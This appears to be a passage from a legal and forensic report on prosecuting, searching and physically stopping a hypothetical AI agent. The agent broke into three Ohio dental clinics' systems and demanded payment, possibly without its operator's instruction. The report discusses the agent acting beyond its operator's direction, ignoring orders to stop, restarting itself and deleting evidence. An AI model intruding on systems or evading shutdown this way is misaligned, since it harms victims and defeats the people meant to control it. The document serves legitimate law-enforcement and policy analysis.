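In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, became the first appeals court to apply the CFAA to an AI agent. The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, with an assistant that can shop for its user. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the page. Only the browser on the user's computer communicates with Amazon.

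Amazon had told Perplexity to stay off its site and had tried to block the assistant. In March a district judge ordered Perplexity to stop, but on August 4 the Ninth Circuit lifted the order. The judges reasoned that the CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, that "whoever" means a person, and that the assistant is a tool. Since Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's, the person accessing Amazon was the user. On August 18 Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, FindLaw reported. The court left the ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

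On this reasoning, the agent in Ohio can't be the offender. The model provider seems less likely to be liable, because its servers only exchange text with a program on the customer's machine. That leaves the operator, whose desktop connects to the clinics.

The ruling doesn't settle whether the operator is guilty, though. Perplexity's users had asked the assistant to shop on Amazon, so the judges didn't need to decide whether a person "intentionally accesses" a site they never told an agent to visit. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) warns that the analysis may change as agents act with less direction from users.

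The Ohio operator's lawyer could also use parts of the ruling. The judges applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour, and they worried about exposing ordinary users to prosecution. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes their warning that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". Ohio is in a different circuit, so its courts may follow the reasoning but don't have to.

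### Whether there is a gap

Cohen and colleagues make the more confident case for existing law. They argue that someone who disables a capable model's safeguards and leaves it connected to outside networks could be reckless under (a)(5)(B), though they acknowledge that no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion. Their recklessness argument covers the damage, but the offence also requires intentional access, which they rely on *Morris* and *Bowen* to establish.

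An article on Mondaq, a website that republishes legal commentary, argues the opposite using a hypothetical hospital that tells its billing agent to maximise receipts and obey the law. When the agent calculates that the hospital may fail, it starts inflating bills to the government. Health care fraud requires a person to act "knowingly and willfully", and the staff were at worst negligent. Constitutional limits also make it hard to imprison people for acts they did not commit, direct or know about. The article suggests that legislatures could lower the required state of mind for some crimes to negligence, or remove that requirement altogether.

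The two sides mostly have different operators in mind. Existing law covers an operator who wanted the break-in, and has a fair chance of covering one who knew about it and let it continue. The gap in the law concerns operators who were merely careless. They could be a large group if, as James Wilson told Krebs on Security, many people start OpenClaw on a laptop without isolating it.

Making it a crime to run an agent carelessly would close the gap, but it could also criminalise people whose agents were hijacked or who had no way of knowing that a popular program was unsafe.

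Federal officials have given little guidance about people who did not intend the harm. At a Senate hearing in September 2026, FBI director Kash Patel suggested that the bureau should focus its resources on people who create models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". He added that the government can't punish someone who lawfully made something that a criminal then altered. Tucker, who reported the remarks, also quoted Attorney General Todd Blanche as promising to investigate "if anyone associated with AI violates criminal law". Patel was mainly discussing the makers of models, and Blanche's remark doesn't specify what counts as a violation.

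President Trump had already directed the attorney general to prioritise enforcement of the CFAA and the laws on identity fraud and wire fraud against anyone who "utilizes AI" to access or damage a computer illegally. The directive is in section 4 of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), and specifically includes the use of AI agents to take data for a criminal purpose. The order may make a federal prosecutor more willing to take the clinics' case, but it creates no new offence and does not change the required states of mind.

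### The British alternative

Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the basic hacking offence in section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires a person to intend to secure unauthorised access. The law firm sees a possible gap in the law for people who negligently or recklessly release a harmful system.

Section 3 of the same Act fills part of that gap, because a British prosecutor using it wouldn't have to prove that the operator intended to gain access to a computer. It covers anyone who does an unauthorised act intending to impair a computer's operation, or while reckless about whether it will. Causing an act counts as doing it. The maximum sentence is ten years.

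The operator must still know that the act is unauthorised. An operator who knows that an agent is probing a clinic's system without permission, and doesn't care whether the system crashes, could be guilty, but one who didn't know the agent was doing this probably couldn't be. Section 3 therefore covers more conduct than (a)(5)(B), without making carelessness with an agent a crime.

### Stopping an operator without proving a crime

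A civil court can sometimes order a person to stop without finding that they meant any harm. A civil claim under the CFAA is a poor way to get such an order, because the Act allows one only against someone who has violated it. A clinic would need to prove the same state of mind as a prosecutor, although to a lower standard of proof. It would usually also need to show losses of at least $5,000.

Ordinary negligence is a better fit. A clinic would have to show that the operator failed to take reasonable care and that the harm was foreseeable. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that foreseeability could become easier to argue as such break-ins become more common. It also describes a new California law, Assembly Bill 316, under which people who develop or use AI can't avoid civil liability by blaming the technology. Jack Nelson, a security executive quoted by Tucker, compared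 a company in this position to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked. The comparison suits a civil claim better than a criminal charge, because owners of dangerous animals often have to pay for injuries they never intended.

A negligence claim mainly leads to compensation, which comes too late to stop an agent that is still running, and many courts reject such claims for purely financial losses. In *Bowen*, the judge dismissed the negligence claim but let the owner pursue a claim for digital trespass. A clinic could also claim trespass, but the operator would answer that they never intended to interfere with its computers.

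Public nuisance is a claim against someone who unreasonably interferes with a right shared by the public, and negligent conduct can be enough. A city or state can ask a court to order the nuisance stopped. Applying nuisance law to an AI agent would be new, but an agent jamming an emergency phone line might fit. Break-ins at three private clinics probably harm too few people to qualify.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general can seek orders against unfair or deceptive business practices, usually without proving that anyone meant to deceive. This would work best against someone whose agent ran a fake online shop or sent misleading offers to consumers. Consumer law fits the Ohio case poorly because the operator may have no customers and the victims are businesses.

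If a clinic or public authority has a suitable claim, it can ask for a temporary restraining order. In urgent cases, a federal judge can grant one for up to 14 days at a time without first telling the other side. The order could require the operator to shut down every copy they control, including the one in Germany, and the judge could punish them for refusing. Companies have also used court orders against botnets.

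Such an order binds people, and it doesn't by itself let police enter the house and take the desktop. If the operator is away or doesn't understand how to stop the agent, the agent will keep running. But an operator who has received the order can no longer say they didn't know, so the criminal case against them becomes much stronger if they then leave the agent running.

### What police could swear to on the first day

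The clinics' case includes demands for money, so the CFAA's extortion offence, (a)(7), may also apply. It requires an intent to extort, and the wording of the demands matters. A threat to release patients' records could qualify, but a polite request for payment for finding a flaw wouldn't. Such a request is close to what the operator says they wanted the agent to make.

To get a warrant, an officer swears to a written statement called an affidavit. On the first day, it could truthfully say that:

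- a computer using a particular internet address entered three clinics' booking systems without permission and obtained appointment records
- each clinic then received a demand for payment, which the officer quotes in full
- the internet provider's records connect that address to the house at those times
- the speed and hours of the activity suggest automated software, possibly an AI agent, and the officer doesn't know whether a person directed it
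- such software usually keeps its instructions, memory and logs on the machine that runs it, and those files could show whether anyone ordered the break-ins or knew about them.

That is probably enough for a search warrant. The judge needs only a fair probability that the house contains evidence of a crime, and break-ins followed by demands for money usually have a person behind them. The officer doesn't have to name an offender or prove anyone's intent. The affidavit could cite (a)(2)(C), (a)(7) if the demands contain a threat, and one of the (a)(5) offences if the agent altered or deleted anything. A local detective might instead cite Ohio's own hacking law, which covers anyone who knowingly gains access to a computer without consent or causes access to be gained. That wording avoids the argument over who "accesses" a computer, but the person must still have acted knowingly.

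The officer shouldn't claim that the operator ordered the attacks or that the agent "committed" a crime. If the operator has denied asking for the attacks, the affidavit should include the denial. Under *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), a court can throw out a warrant if the officer lied about something essential or showed reckless disregard for the truth, and many courts apply the same rule to omitted facts. Including the denial is unlikely to defeat the application, because the Supreme Court held in *District of Columbia v. Wesby* (2018) that officers with probable cause don't have to rule out a suspect's innocent explanation.

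A warrant could be harder to get if the model provider's records arrive before police apply and show that the operator told the agent never to enter a system without permission. The officer would have to tell the judge about that instruction, and it would make the case for a crime by the operator much weaker. Police might still suspect that a stranger had taken over the agent. The desktop could then hold evidence against that person, and a warrant can cover the home of someone who isn't a suspect.

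Without such a suspicion, police could ask for the operator's consent. An operator who never wanted the break-ins has good reason to shut down both copies and hand over the desktop. But asking also warns a guilty operator, who could wipe the machine before officers return with a warrant.

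## Entering the premises and seizing the computer

Police in the Ohio case would normally get a search warrant before entering the premises. The Fourth Amendment requires probable cause and a description of the place officers will search and the things they will take. Writing that description needs more thought than usual here, because search warrants exist mainly for collecting evidence, and police also want to stop the break-ins.

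### What the warrant should describe

A network address can identify a house, but not a room or a particular computer. If several tenants share the house, a court may treat each locked bedroom as a separate home. The affidavit should therefore explain why officers expect to find the computer in the operator's room or a shared room.

The US Department of Justice's *Searching & Seizing Computers and Obtaining Electronic Evidence in Criminal Investigation Manual* dates from 2009, but its advice on how a warrant should describe the things to be seized is still useful to federal prosecutors. According to the manual, the most important decision is whether to seize the computer or only the information on it. The warrant should name the computer if someone used it to commit the crime, and describe the evidence if the computer merely stores it.

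The Ohio desktop is both a tool used in the crime and a store of evidence. If the warrant covered only information, officers could copy the drive but would have little reason to keep the computer afterwards, and the agent could start again. The warrant should also name the desktop as property used in a crime, which Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure allows.

The description of the information has to be narrow. Courts have struck down warrants for "any and all" data on a computer. The federal appeals court that covers Ohio held in *United States v. Ford* (1999) that a broad description is invalid if police knew the relevant dates and left them out. The Justice Department manual suggests starting with all records relating to a named crime, limiting them by suspect and period, and then listing examples. For an agent, the examples would include:

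- the agent program and its settings, which show whether the operator had to approve risky commands
- the instructions, memory files and scheduled jobs, which show what the operator asked for and what may start later
- the model files, which show which model the agent used and whether anyone had altered it
- credentials, including any that belong to the clinics
- logs of commands, messages and network connections
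- signs of who used the computer, including anyone who controlled it from elsewhere.

The last item could clear the operator. The manual advises investigators to consider whether malware was responsible, and says a simple virus check on a copy of the drive can often rule it out. That check wouldn't show that a stranger had typed instructions into an exposed OpenClaw control page, because the program would be working normally. Investigators would also need the connection logs.

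### Taking the computer first and reading it later

Rule 41(e)(2)(B) lets officers seize or copy storage devices and review the contents later. Dennis, in *Regulating Search Warrant Execution Procedure for Stored Electronic Communications*, attributes this two-step process to the volume of electronic records. Officers have up to 14 days to carry out the seizure, but that deadline doesn't apply to the later review. They must carry out the seizure in the daytime unless the judge has good cause to allow another time. A local detective would use Ohio's rule, which allows only three days for the search.

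The later review is still a search, so officers must keep to what the warrant describes. A family's desktop may also hold tax returns, medical letters and a child's homework. Courts let investigators look briefly at a file to see whether the warrant covers it, but the investigators must stop once it clearly doesn't. In an agent case, they could start with the agent's folder, but they would have to look further because an agent with access to the whole computer can save files anywhere.

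A small office server is a harder case because taking it could close the business. The Justice Department manual says that investigators can sometimes copy a drive on site instead of removing it, but copying the server leaves the agent on it. Officers could seize only the drive that holds the agent, or ask the owner to delete the agent once they have a copy. An owner who didn't know about the agent would probably agree.

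### When the occupant isn't a suspect

Police with a warrant can search premises even if the person at the door isn't a suspect, but a housemate or the owner of a computer that somebody else hijacked. The Supreme Court upheld this kind of search in *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978). A student newspaper had published photographs of a hospital protest where demonstrators injured nine police officers. Police got a warrant to search its office for more photographs, although they didn't suspect its staff of anything.

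The Court upheld the use of a warrant. It reasoned that search warrants target places and things, so police need good reason to believe the evidence is there but don't need to suspect the owner. Congress later gave newsrooms extra protection, but the rule still applies to ordinary homes.

*Zurcher* doesn't justify arresting the occupant. An arrest requires probable cause that the person arrested committed a crime, and the police in Ohio may not have it on the first day.

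### Entering without a warrant

Suppose officers visit the house to ask questions, and the operator says "it's doing it right now" and starts to shut the door. Police may enter a home without a warrant in an emergency, which lawyers call exigent circumstances. In *Kentucky v. King* (2011), the Supreme Court listed emergencies that qualify, including protecting someone from imminent injury, chasing a fleeing suspect and preventing the imminent destruction of evidence.

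The officers in that case smelled marijuana outside an apartment, banged on the door and shouted "police". They heard movement, concluded someone was destroying drugs, and kicked the door in. The Court held that police can rely on an emergency their own knock caused, provided they hadn't violated the Fourth Amendment or threatened to. So officers in Ohio wouldn't lose the exception merely because their visit made the operator panic.

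They would still have to prove there was an emergency. The Congressional Research Service's *Warrantless, Police-Triggered Exigent Searches* (2011) points out that the Court only assumed there was one in *King*, and says courts might respond with stricter standards. When the case went back to Kentucky, the state's supreme court found in 2012 that the sounds of movement weren't enough.

Officers can often secure the premises and get a warrant instead. In the Supreme Court's *Illinois v. McArthur* (2001), a woman told police that her husband had hidden marijuana under the couch in their trailer. For about two hours, one officer kept the husband from going back inside alone while the other got a warrant. The Court approved because the police had probable cause, had good reason to fear he would destroy the drugs, didn't search until they had the warrant, and kept him out no longer than necessary.

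This kind of hold works less well against an agent. It keeps the operator away from the desktop, but the agent inside can continue attacking the clinics. The police in *McArthur* let the husband go in for cigarettes and to make phone calls while an officer watched from the doorway, but the Ohio operator might need only a phone to tell the agent to delete its logs.

In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to search the data on an arrested person's phone, but it considered it sensible to let officers seize and secure the phone while they applied for one. The government had argued that a remote signal could wipe a phone before police got a warrant. The Court had seen only a couple of anecdotal examples of this, and noted that officers could switch a phone off or put it in a Faraday bag, which blocks radio signals. It said police might still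 be able to search a phone immediately if they faced a real "now or never" threat.

An agent may make that threat more realistic, because a scheduled job or the copy in Germany could delete files without anyone using a phone. But officers would need evidence of the threat, such as a message from the operator about wiping the machine. Files could be deleted on any networked computer, so a court that treated that possibility alone as enough would almost abolish the warrant requirement for computers.

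### Whether an agent's continuing attacks are an emergency

Preventing the destruction of evidence is an established ground for police to enter premises, but it is much less clear whether they can enter to stop an agent from damaging computers elsewhere.

A prosecutor could point out that the test in *King* is whether the need is so compelling that acting without a warrant is objectively reasonable, and that the Court didn't say its list of emergencies was complete. The best comparison is *Michigan v. Tyler* (1978), in which the Supreme Court said that a burning building justifies entry without a warrant. A fire would spread while firefighters waited for a judge, and an agent can reach another victim in seconds. Entering only to disconnect the computer would also be less intrusive than searching the house, and officers could then wait for a warrant before reading anything.

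The defence would answer that firefighters enter the building that is on fire and can put the fire out there, whereas the clinics under attack are elsewhere. The clinics can take their booking systems offline, and the internet provider could cut the line to the house. Police also cannot be confident that disconnecting the desktop would end the attacks, since a second copy may be running. In *Caniglia v. Strom* (2021), the Supreme Court refused to recognise a general power to enter homes for the public's safety. Officers can also apply for a warrant by phone, which would delay stopping the agent by perhaps an hour.

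When the victims are three dental clinics, the defence probably has the better argument, because the harm is mostly financial and an hour's delay is unlikely to change it much. If the agent were interfering with hospital equipment or an emergency phone line, police could rely on their established power to protect people from imminent injury. It is unusual for the person at risk to be somewhere other than the premises police enter, but *Riley* gives the example of a suspect texting an accomplice who is about to detonate a bomb. Police in that example had already seized the phone, so it is better support for treating a remote threat as urgent than for forcing entry.

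The cases between these are harder. An agent deleting a small company's only records could do permanent damage within an hour, although nobody would be hurt. Police in that position should call a judge on the way to the house.

### Consent from operators and housemates

Police can enter without a warrant if the operator consents. The consent should be in writing and should list what officers may do, including stopping the agent, because permission to "look around" may not cover taking a computer away. Police who find evidence should still get a warrant, because a full review can take weeks and the operator can withdraw consent before the search is finished.

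A housemate can let officers into shared rooms. In *United States v. Matlock* (1974), the Supreme Court allowed a person with joint access to consent even if an absent occupant would have objected. But under *Georgia v. Randolph* (2006), police can't rely on that consent if the suspect is present and refuses. A landlord generally can't consent to a search of a tenant's home.

Passwords can also affect whether a housemate can consent to a search. If the operator and a housemate share an unprotected desktop in the living room, the housemate can probably agree to a search of it. If the operator's files have a password that the housemate doesn't know, a court may compare them to a locked box in a shared room. The housemate might still give officers useful information, such as which computer stays on all night.

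### Passwords and fingerprints

A warrant lets officers take an encrypted computer, but it doesn't oblige the operator to tell them the password. The Fifth Amendment protects people from having to testify against themselves, and courts disagree about whether it covers passwords. In 2019, Pennsylvania's supreme court refused to make a suspect reveal the password to an encrypted desktop, because that would force him to disclose the contents of his mind. New Jersey's supreme court allowed an order for a suspect's phone passcodes in 2020. The police already knew that he owned the phones and knew the passcodes, so the court reasoned that disclosing the passcodes would tell the police nothing important.

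An order like the one in New Jersey would be harder to justify if several people used the Ohio desktop, because giving the password would show that the operator could get into the machine, which the prosecution may need to prove.

Courts also disagree about whether police can make someone unlock a device with a fingerprint or face scan. In *United States v. Payne* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that officers could use a man's thumb to unlock his phone, much as they could take his fingerprints. In *United States v. Brown* (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, held that agents had violated the Fifth Amendment by making a man unlock his phone with his thumb, because this revealed that he controlled the phone and knew how to open it. Officers can reduce the risk of a violation by getting specific permission in the warrant and choosing the finger themselves.

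An examiner can read OpenClaw's plain-text files without a password unless the drive is encrypted. Even an encrypted drive is usually unlocked while the agent is running, which is one reason to think carefully before switching the computer off.

### What officers may do to a running agent

A warrant worded "seize the desktop" doesn't specify whether officers may switch the computer off, leave it running or type commands into it. There is no case about a seized AI agent to follow, so the answer has to come from general search law.

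Switching the computer off is the easiest action to defend. Officers can't take a desktop away without unplugging it, and the Supreme Court held in *Dalia v. United States* (1979) that a warrant doesn't have to specify how officers will execute it, though a court can later decide whether they acted reasonably.

The warrant should also cover leaving the computer on long enough to copy its memory. Leaving the agent online for days to see whom it contacts may require a wiretap order if officers read new messages as they arrive, and a wiretap order has stricter requirements than a search warrant. It would also allow further attacks from a machine the police control, and a clinic that lost data during those days would have good reason to complain.

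Listing the running programs, copying a log and ending the agent program do no more than help officers find or secure what the warrant describes. Typing a question to the agent is harder to justify that way, because the reply would be new text instead of existing evidence, and the exchange could change the agent's memory files or lead it to run another command. The agent may also ignore an order to stop, so officers who have authority to stop it should end the program instead of telling the agent to stop.

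Police need separate authority to use the agent's credentials to log in to an account or the German server, because the warrant doesn't describe those places. *Riley* compared searching remote files through a phone to finding a key in someone's pocket and using it to search a house.

### Powers in England and Wales

Under section 8 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a magistrate can issue a warrant if there are reasonable grounds to believe that someone has committed an indictable offence (one serious enough for a jury trial) and that the premises contain evidence of substantial value. Police must usually also show that they can't get in by agreement or that asking first could ruin the search. The hacking offences in the Computer Misuse Act qualify, but the intent problem remains, because there must be reasonable grounds to believe that a person committed one.

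Once officers are lawfully inside, section 19 lets them seize evidence of any offence if necessary to prevent it from being lost, altered or destroyed. They can also require people to produce electronic information accessible from the premises, in a form that officers can take away and read. Section 20 extends this power to require information to other statutory powers of seizure, including section 8 warrants. A US officer has no equivalent general power to demand that an occupant produce data. But sections 19 and 20 both concern evidence, and neither refers to stopping a program that is causing harm.

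Section 17 of the same Act might help in an emergency, since it lets police enter without a warrant to save life or limb or prevent serious damage to property. But an English court might not accept that deleted appointments are damaged property, so section 17 might not cover the dental clinics' case.

In the UK, police can serve a notice under section 49 of the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 requiring a suspect to disclose a key, such as a password, or make encrypted data readable. They usually need a judge's permission. The demand must be proportionate, and police must reasonably believe that the person has the key. Someone who knowingly refuses can go to prison for up to two years, or five in cases involving national security or child indecency. In 2008 the Court of Appeal largely rejected the argument that these notices breach the privilege against self-incrimination, because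 a key exists independently of the suspect's will. It accepted, however, that a suspect's knowledge of the key could itself be incriminating. An innocent operator may not know the password to an account that the agent created for itself, so police should ask only for keys that the operator is likely to have.

### A draft warrant for the Ohio house

A federal warrant for the invented case could look like this in outline:

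| Part | Draft wording |
| --- | --- |
| Place | The house at the stated address, including the operator's bedroom and all shared rooms, but not locked rooms that only other tenants use |
| Offences | Unauthorised access under 18 U.S.C. 1030(a)(2)(C), with extortion or damage added if the clinics' evidence supports them |
| Computer | The desktop that ran the agent during the three intrusions, and its attached drives, as property used in the offences |
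| Other devices | Phones and storage devices that officers reasonably believe the operator used to control the agent or store its files |
| Information | Records of the three intrusions and payment demands, created since the agent's installation, including its program, instructions, memory, scheduled jobs, model files, credentials and logs, and records showing who controlled it |
| Handling | Officers may disconnect the desktop, switch it off, or keep it on while they copy its memory and end the agent program. They may not give the agent new tasks or use its credentials on other systems |
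| Unlocking | Officers may apply the operator's finger or face to the sensor on a device covered by the warrant |
| Review | Examiners may copy the devices and search them elsewhere, starting with the agent's folder, and must set aside unrelated private files |
| Timing | Officers must enter within 14 days, between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. |

The handling clause is the unusual part. The Justice Department manual, which is written from the prosecutors' side, advises against letting a judge limit the methods of a search. It also warns officers to obey any limits the judge does impose, because a court may otherwise exclude the evidence. Police therefore have some reason to leave the clause out and rely on *Dalia*. But officers at the desktop may have to decide within minutes whether to end a program that is attacking someone, and it would help them to know that a judge has approved ending it.

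### Getting the computer back

After the seizure, the operator can ask a federal court to return the desktop under Rule 41(g). They don't have to show that the search was unlawful, because the rule also covers people who have lost the use of their property. The court must receive evidence on any disputed facts it needs to decide, but it doesn't have to obtain that evidence for the operator, a distinction the judge drew in *Pitts v. US* (2026).

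Police can normally keep the computer while they need it for an investigation or trial. They should return a housemate's laptop much sooner, once examiners have copied it or found that it is unrelated to the agent. The law also limits how long police can keep copies and how they can search them. In *Richman v. United States*, a federal judge found in 2025 that the government had violated a law professor's rights by keeping a complete copy of his computer for years after the relevant investigation ended, and later searching it without a warrant for evidence against someone else.

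If prosecutors can't show that anyone intended the break-ins, the operator may be entitled to get the desktop back with a working agent on it. The government can sometimes keep a computer permanently through forfeiture, but the hacking law's forfeiture provisions depend on a violation of that law. Under Rule 41(g), the judge can attach conditions to the computer's return to protect its use as evidence, but the rule doesn't mention preventing future harm. Police could withhold the clinics' stolen passwords and ask the operator to agree to have the agent deleted. If the operator refuses, the clinics may have to ask a civil court for an order barring the operator from running it again.

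## Choosing between cutting the network, cutting the power and leaving the machine on

If the agent is still running when an officer reaches the Ohio desktop, disconnecting the computer from every network and leaving it switched on will usually stop the break-ins at the clinics and preserve the volatile evidence. Volatile evidence is data that disappears when a program ends or the computer loses power. This works because the agent reaches the clinics over the network, while most of the evidence is inside the machine.

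A disconnected agent can still do damage. The Ohio agent can keep running commands and deleting files because its model is local. Officers therefore need a second step, which depends on how the operator set up the machine.

### Five ways to stop an agent

Suspending a process freezes one running program and leaves its data in memory. Pausing a virtual machine freezes a whole simulated computer, such as the one MJ Rathbun's operator described using.

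| Action | Harm it stops | Evidence it destroys | What it may trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Isolate the network | Attacks on outside computers from this machine, but nothing the agent does on the machine itself | Very little, mainly the live connections | A program that wipes data when it goes offline, or a switch to a mobile connection |
| Pause the virtual machine | Everything inside the virtual machine, but nothing outside it | Very little, though saving the paused state may overwrite deleted files | A program outside the virtual machine that restarts it, or overdue jobs when someone resumes it |
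| Suspend the process | New actions by the agent program, but not commands it has already started | Very little, because the program's memory stays in place | A watchdog, which is a program that restarts another one when it stops responding |
| Shut down normally | Everything on the machine | Working memory, encryption keys held there and some temporary files | Shutdown scripts that delete evidence |
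| Pull the power | Everything on the machine, at once | The same, plus any file the computer was halfway through writing | An uncontrolled stop of attached equipment, or a restart of the agent when the power returns |

Police guidance on running computers is mostly about protecting evidence and barely covers victims elsewhere. The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), a US body that writes guidance for forensic examiners, issued a draft of *Best Practices for Digital Evidence Collection* in June 2025. The draft advises officers to look for destructive activity and stop it, which on a desktop means pulling the plug from the back of the machine. Cutting the power makes sense if a program is wiping the disk, but if the agent is attacking somebody else's computer, pulling the network cable stops the attack just as quickly and saves far more evidence.

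Disconnecting the machine from the network also has risks. Brezinski and Killalea (2002), in *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving*, warn that it can set off a "deadman switch", a program that wipes evidence when it detects that the computer is offline. Even without such a switch, an agent that loses its connection may simply retry, but it may also look for another network or start deleting files. Someone should therefore watch the screen after the cable is unplugged.

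### What disappears first

Examiners collect the shortest-lived evidence first, a principle they call the order of volatility. The usual reference is RFC 3227, by Brezinski and Killalea. RFC 3227 lists an example order that starts with the processor's registers and cache, followed by working memory and the lists of running programs and network connections. Next come temporary files, the disk, logs on other computers, the physical layout of the network and, finally, archived backups.

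Later guidance differs on the order of the early steps. The *ACPO Good Practice Guide for Digital Evidence* (Williams, 2012), written for police in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, advises copying working memory first because running any other tool will probably overwrite part of it. SWGDE's *Best Practices for Computer Forensic Acquisition*, reissued in August 2025, recommends recording running programs and network connections before copying memory, and leaving memory until last if copying it might crash the computer.

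When a machine is running an agent, it helps to list the running programs first, because an examiner has to find the agent before suspending it. Listing them takes seconds and changes little on the machine, and the examiner can copy the memory right afterwards.

How much evidence police lose without the memory depends on the software. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (Murtuza, 2026) tested three programs that run open-weight models, on both Windows and Linux. Murtuza gave each program ten prompts, shut the computer down normally and searched the disk. LM Studio had kept every prompt and reply. Ollama had kept every prompt typed at its command line, but not the replies. When used interactively, llama.cpp left no recoverable prompts on the disk.

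An agent program normally sends prompts to a local model through a software connection, and Ollama's history file didn't record prompts sent that way. If the agent program keeps its own transcripts, as OpenClaw does, police may not need the model software's records. But if a home-made agent program keeps no transcripts, the computer's working memory could be the only place to find the agent's latest instructions.

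### Why encryption makes a power cut costly

An encrypted disk is usually readable while the computer is on, because working memory holds the key. Once the computer loses power, police need a recovery key or the password, which the operator may not be required to hand over. Cutting the power to save a few log files could therefore leave police unable to read anything on the disk.

Police may still be able to unlock an encrypted disk with a recovery key. SWGDE notes that these keys may be on removable drives, on paper or with a cloud company that police can compel to hand them over. Moving the disk to another computer may not help, because some machines have a security chip that ties the disk to that machine. Starting the original computer again may unlock its disk, but it may also start the agent.

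SWGDE therefore recommends copying the readable files, exporting the encryption keys and saving any unsaved documents before a shutdown. It also warns that a cryptocurrency wallet may be open only while the computer is running. That could matter in Ohio if the clinics' payments were going to a wallet on the desktop, although officers would first need to settle their legal authority to take its contents.

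### Copying the working memory

Guidance from Williams and SWGDE supports roughly this procedure:

1. Before the visit, put trusted capture tools on an external drive with more free space than the computer is likely to have memory. Record the drive's serial number, so that examiners can later distinguish its traces from those of the operator's devices.
2. At the computer, photograph the screen and note any difference between its clock and the real time.
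3. Connect the drive and run the capture tool from it with administrator rights. The computer's own programs aren't safe to rely on, because an intruder or the agent may have altered them.
4. Save the copy to the external drive. Saving it to the computer's own disk could overwrite deleted files.
5. Eject the drive properly, then check the copy on a police computer and record its hash, a mathematical fingerprint that will reveal any later change.
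6. Copy any files that encryption would lock, then cut the power.

Murtuza used the tools WinPmem for Windows and LiME for Linux. LiME has to match the exact version of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, so an examiner may first have to build it for that machine.

The computer's memory keeps changing while examiners copy it, so the beginning and end of the copy may not match. Examiners call this smear. Suspending the agent program first reduces smear, at least in that program's memory. Pausing a virtual machine avoids smear inside that machine, and software such as VirtualBox can then save its memory to a file. SWGDE's 2025 draft advises consulting someone more experienced before dealing with a computer that hosts virtual machines.

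Copying memory always changes some data on the computer. UK police principles normally forbid changing data that a court may rely on, but let a competent person access the original data if they can explain why they did it and what effect it had. These principles are still in use, and Immigration Enforcement's *Digital devices seizure and retention and data extraction policy* requires the agency's investigators to follow them. Williams recommends using a script, so that the examiner can say exactly which commands ran and what traces they left.

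A model that runs on a home computer often sits in the graphics card's own memory, which is harder to capture because WinPmem and LiME don't copy it. Police should plan as though they have no validated tool for this. Nvidia, which makes many of these cards, has released a Linux utility called cuda-checkpoint that moves a program's data from the card into working memory, where an ordinary capture could reach it. Nvidia designed it for saving and resuming long computations, so an examiner should test it on a similar machine before using it on evidence.

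The loss of the card's contents may be modest, since most of it is the model, which is usually also on the disk. The rest includes working data from the text the model is processing, and that text normally also passes through the agent program's ordinary memory.

### What can restart, reconnect or alert the agent

A program that officers end may start again, because the operator may have installed it as a service, which the operating system can restart automatically. Murtuza found that Ollama's Linux installer sets up the model software as a service that, by default, restarts a few seconds after it stops. A restarted program doesn't keep what it previously held in memory, so officers who end the agent program lose evidence and may have to stop it again. Suspending it is safer, but they should look for a watchdog at the same time.

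Scheduled jobs can have the same effect. OpenClaw's own jobs stop when its main program stops, but an agent that can run commands could also have added jobs to the operating system's scheduler. There is more than one list to check even within OpenClaw. Gruber and Hilgert found that it responded to the same request for a reminder sometimes by creating a scheduled job and sometimes by editing a separate file of tasks that it checks periodically.

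A computer can also stay online after officers unplug its network cable. Williams advises looking for Wi-Fi, phones and plug-in adapters that use the mobile network, and network connections that run through the house's electrical wiring. To isolate the whole house, Williams recommends unplugging the internet line but leaving the router on, because the router can show which devices are connected to it. But the desktop can still reach other devices in the house, so officers should disconnect it too.

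Even if police keep the operator away from the keyboard, the operator or an accomplice may be able to control the agent through a messaging app. Disconnecting the computer from the network blocks new messages, but the messaging service may hold them and deliver them when somebody reconnects the computer. The first message the agent receives could then be an order to delete its files.

Officers can also alert the agent by using the machine, even if they never type into its chat window. An agent with access to the command line can list running programs, read saved command histories or take screenshots. Officers should keep their notes and messages on their own devices. If they have to use the desktop before suspending the agent, they should type as little as possible.

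### When the agent controls equipment

An agent may control a heater, a door lock, a pump or a workshop machine. Switching off the computer stops the agent's commands but may not make the equipment safe. A heater might stay at its last setting, and a pump that prevents a flood might stop. Cutting the network can have the same effects if the commands travel over it.

The international machinery standard IEC 60204-1 distinguishes between cutting a machine's power immediately and bringing the machine to a controlled stop first. For some machines, cutting the power immediately is more dangerous, for example if a motor is holding up a load.

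Before disconnecting the computer, officers should ask what it controls and look for cables and smart-home devices. If they find dangerous equipment, they should make it safe with its own controls or emergency stop before isolating the computer. SWGDE's draft lists home automation among the situations that may need a specialist. If someone depends on the equipment for medical reasons, officers need medical help before they touch the computer.

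### A rule for deciding

The order below puts people first, then the victims' computers, then the evidence.

1. If stopping the computer could hurt someone through attached equipment, make the equipment safe.
2. If the agent can reach outside computers, cut every network connection at once. Don't wait to copy the memory.
3. If the agent is still doing damage on the machine, suspend the agent program or pause its virtual machine.
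4. If that fails, compare what the agent is destroying with what a power cut would destroy. If the disk has no encryption, or police have a password that works, pull the power. If the disk is encrypted and police have no password, leave the power on unless someone is in danger or the agent is about to destroy most of the useful evidence.
5. If the agent is no longer doing damage, copy the memory and any files that encryption would lock, then pull the power.

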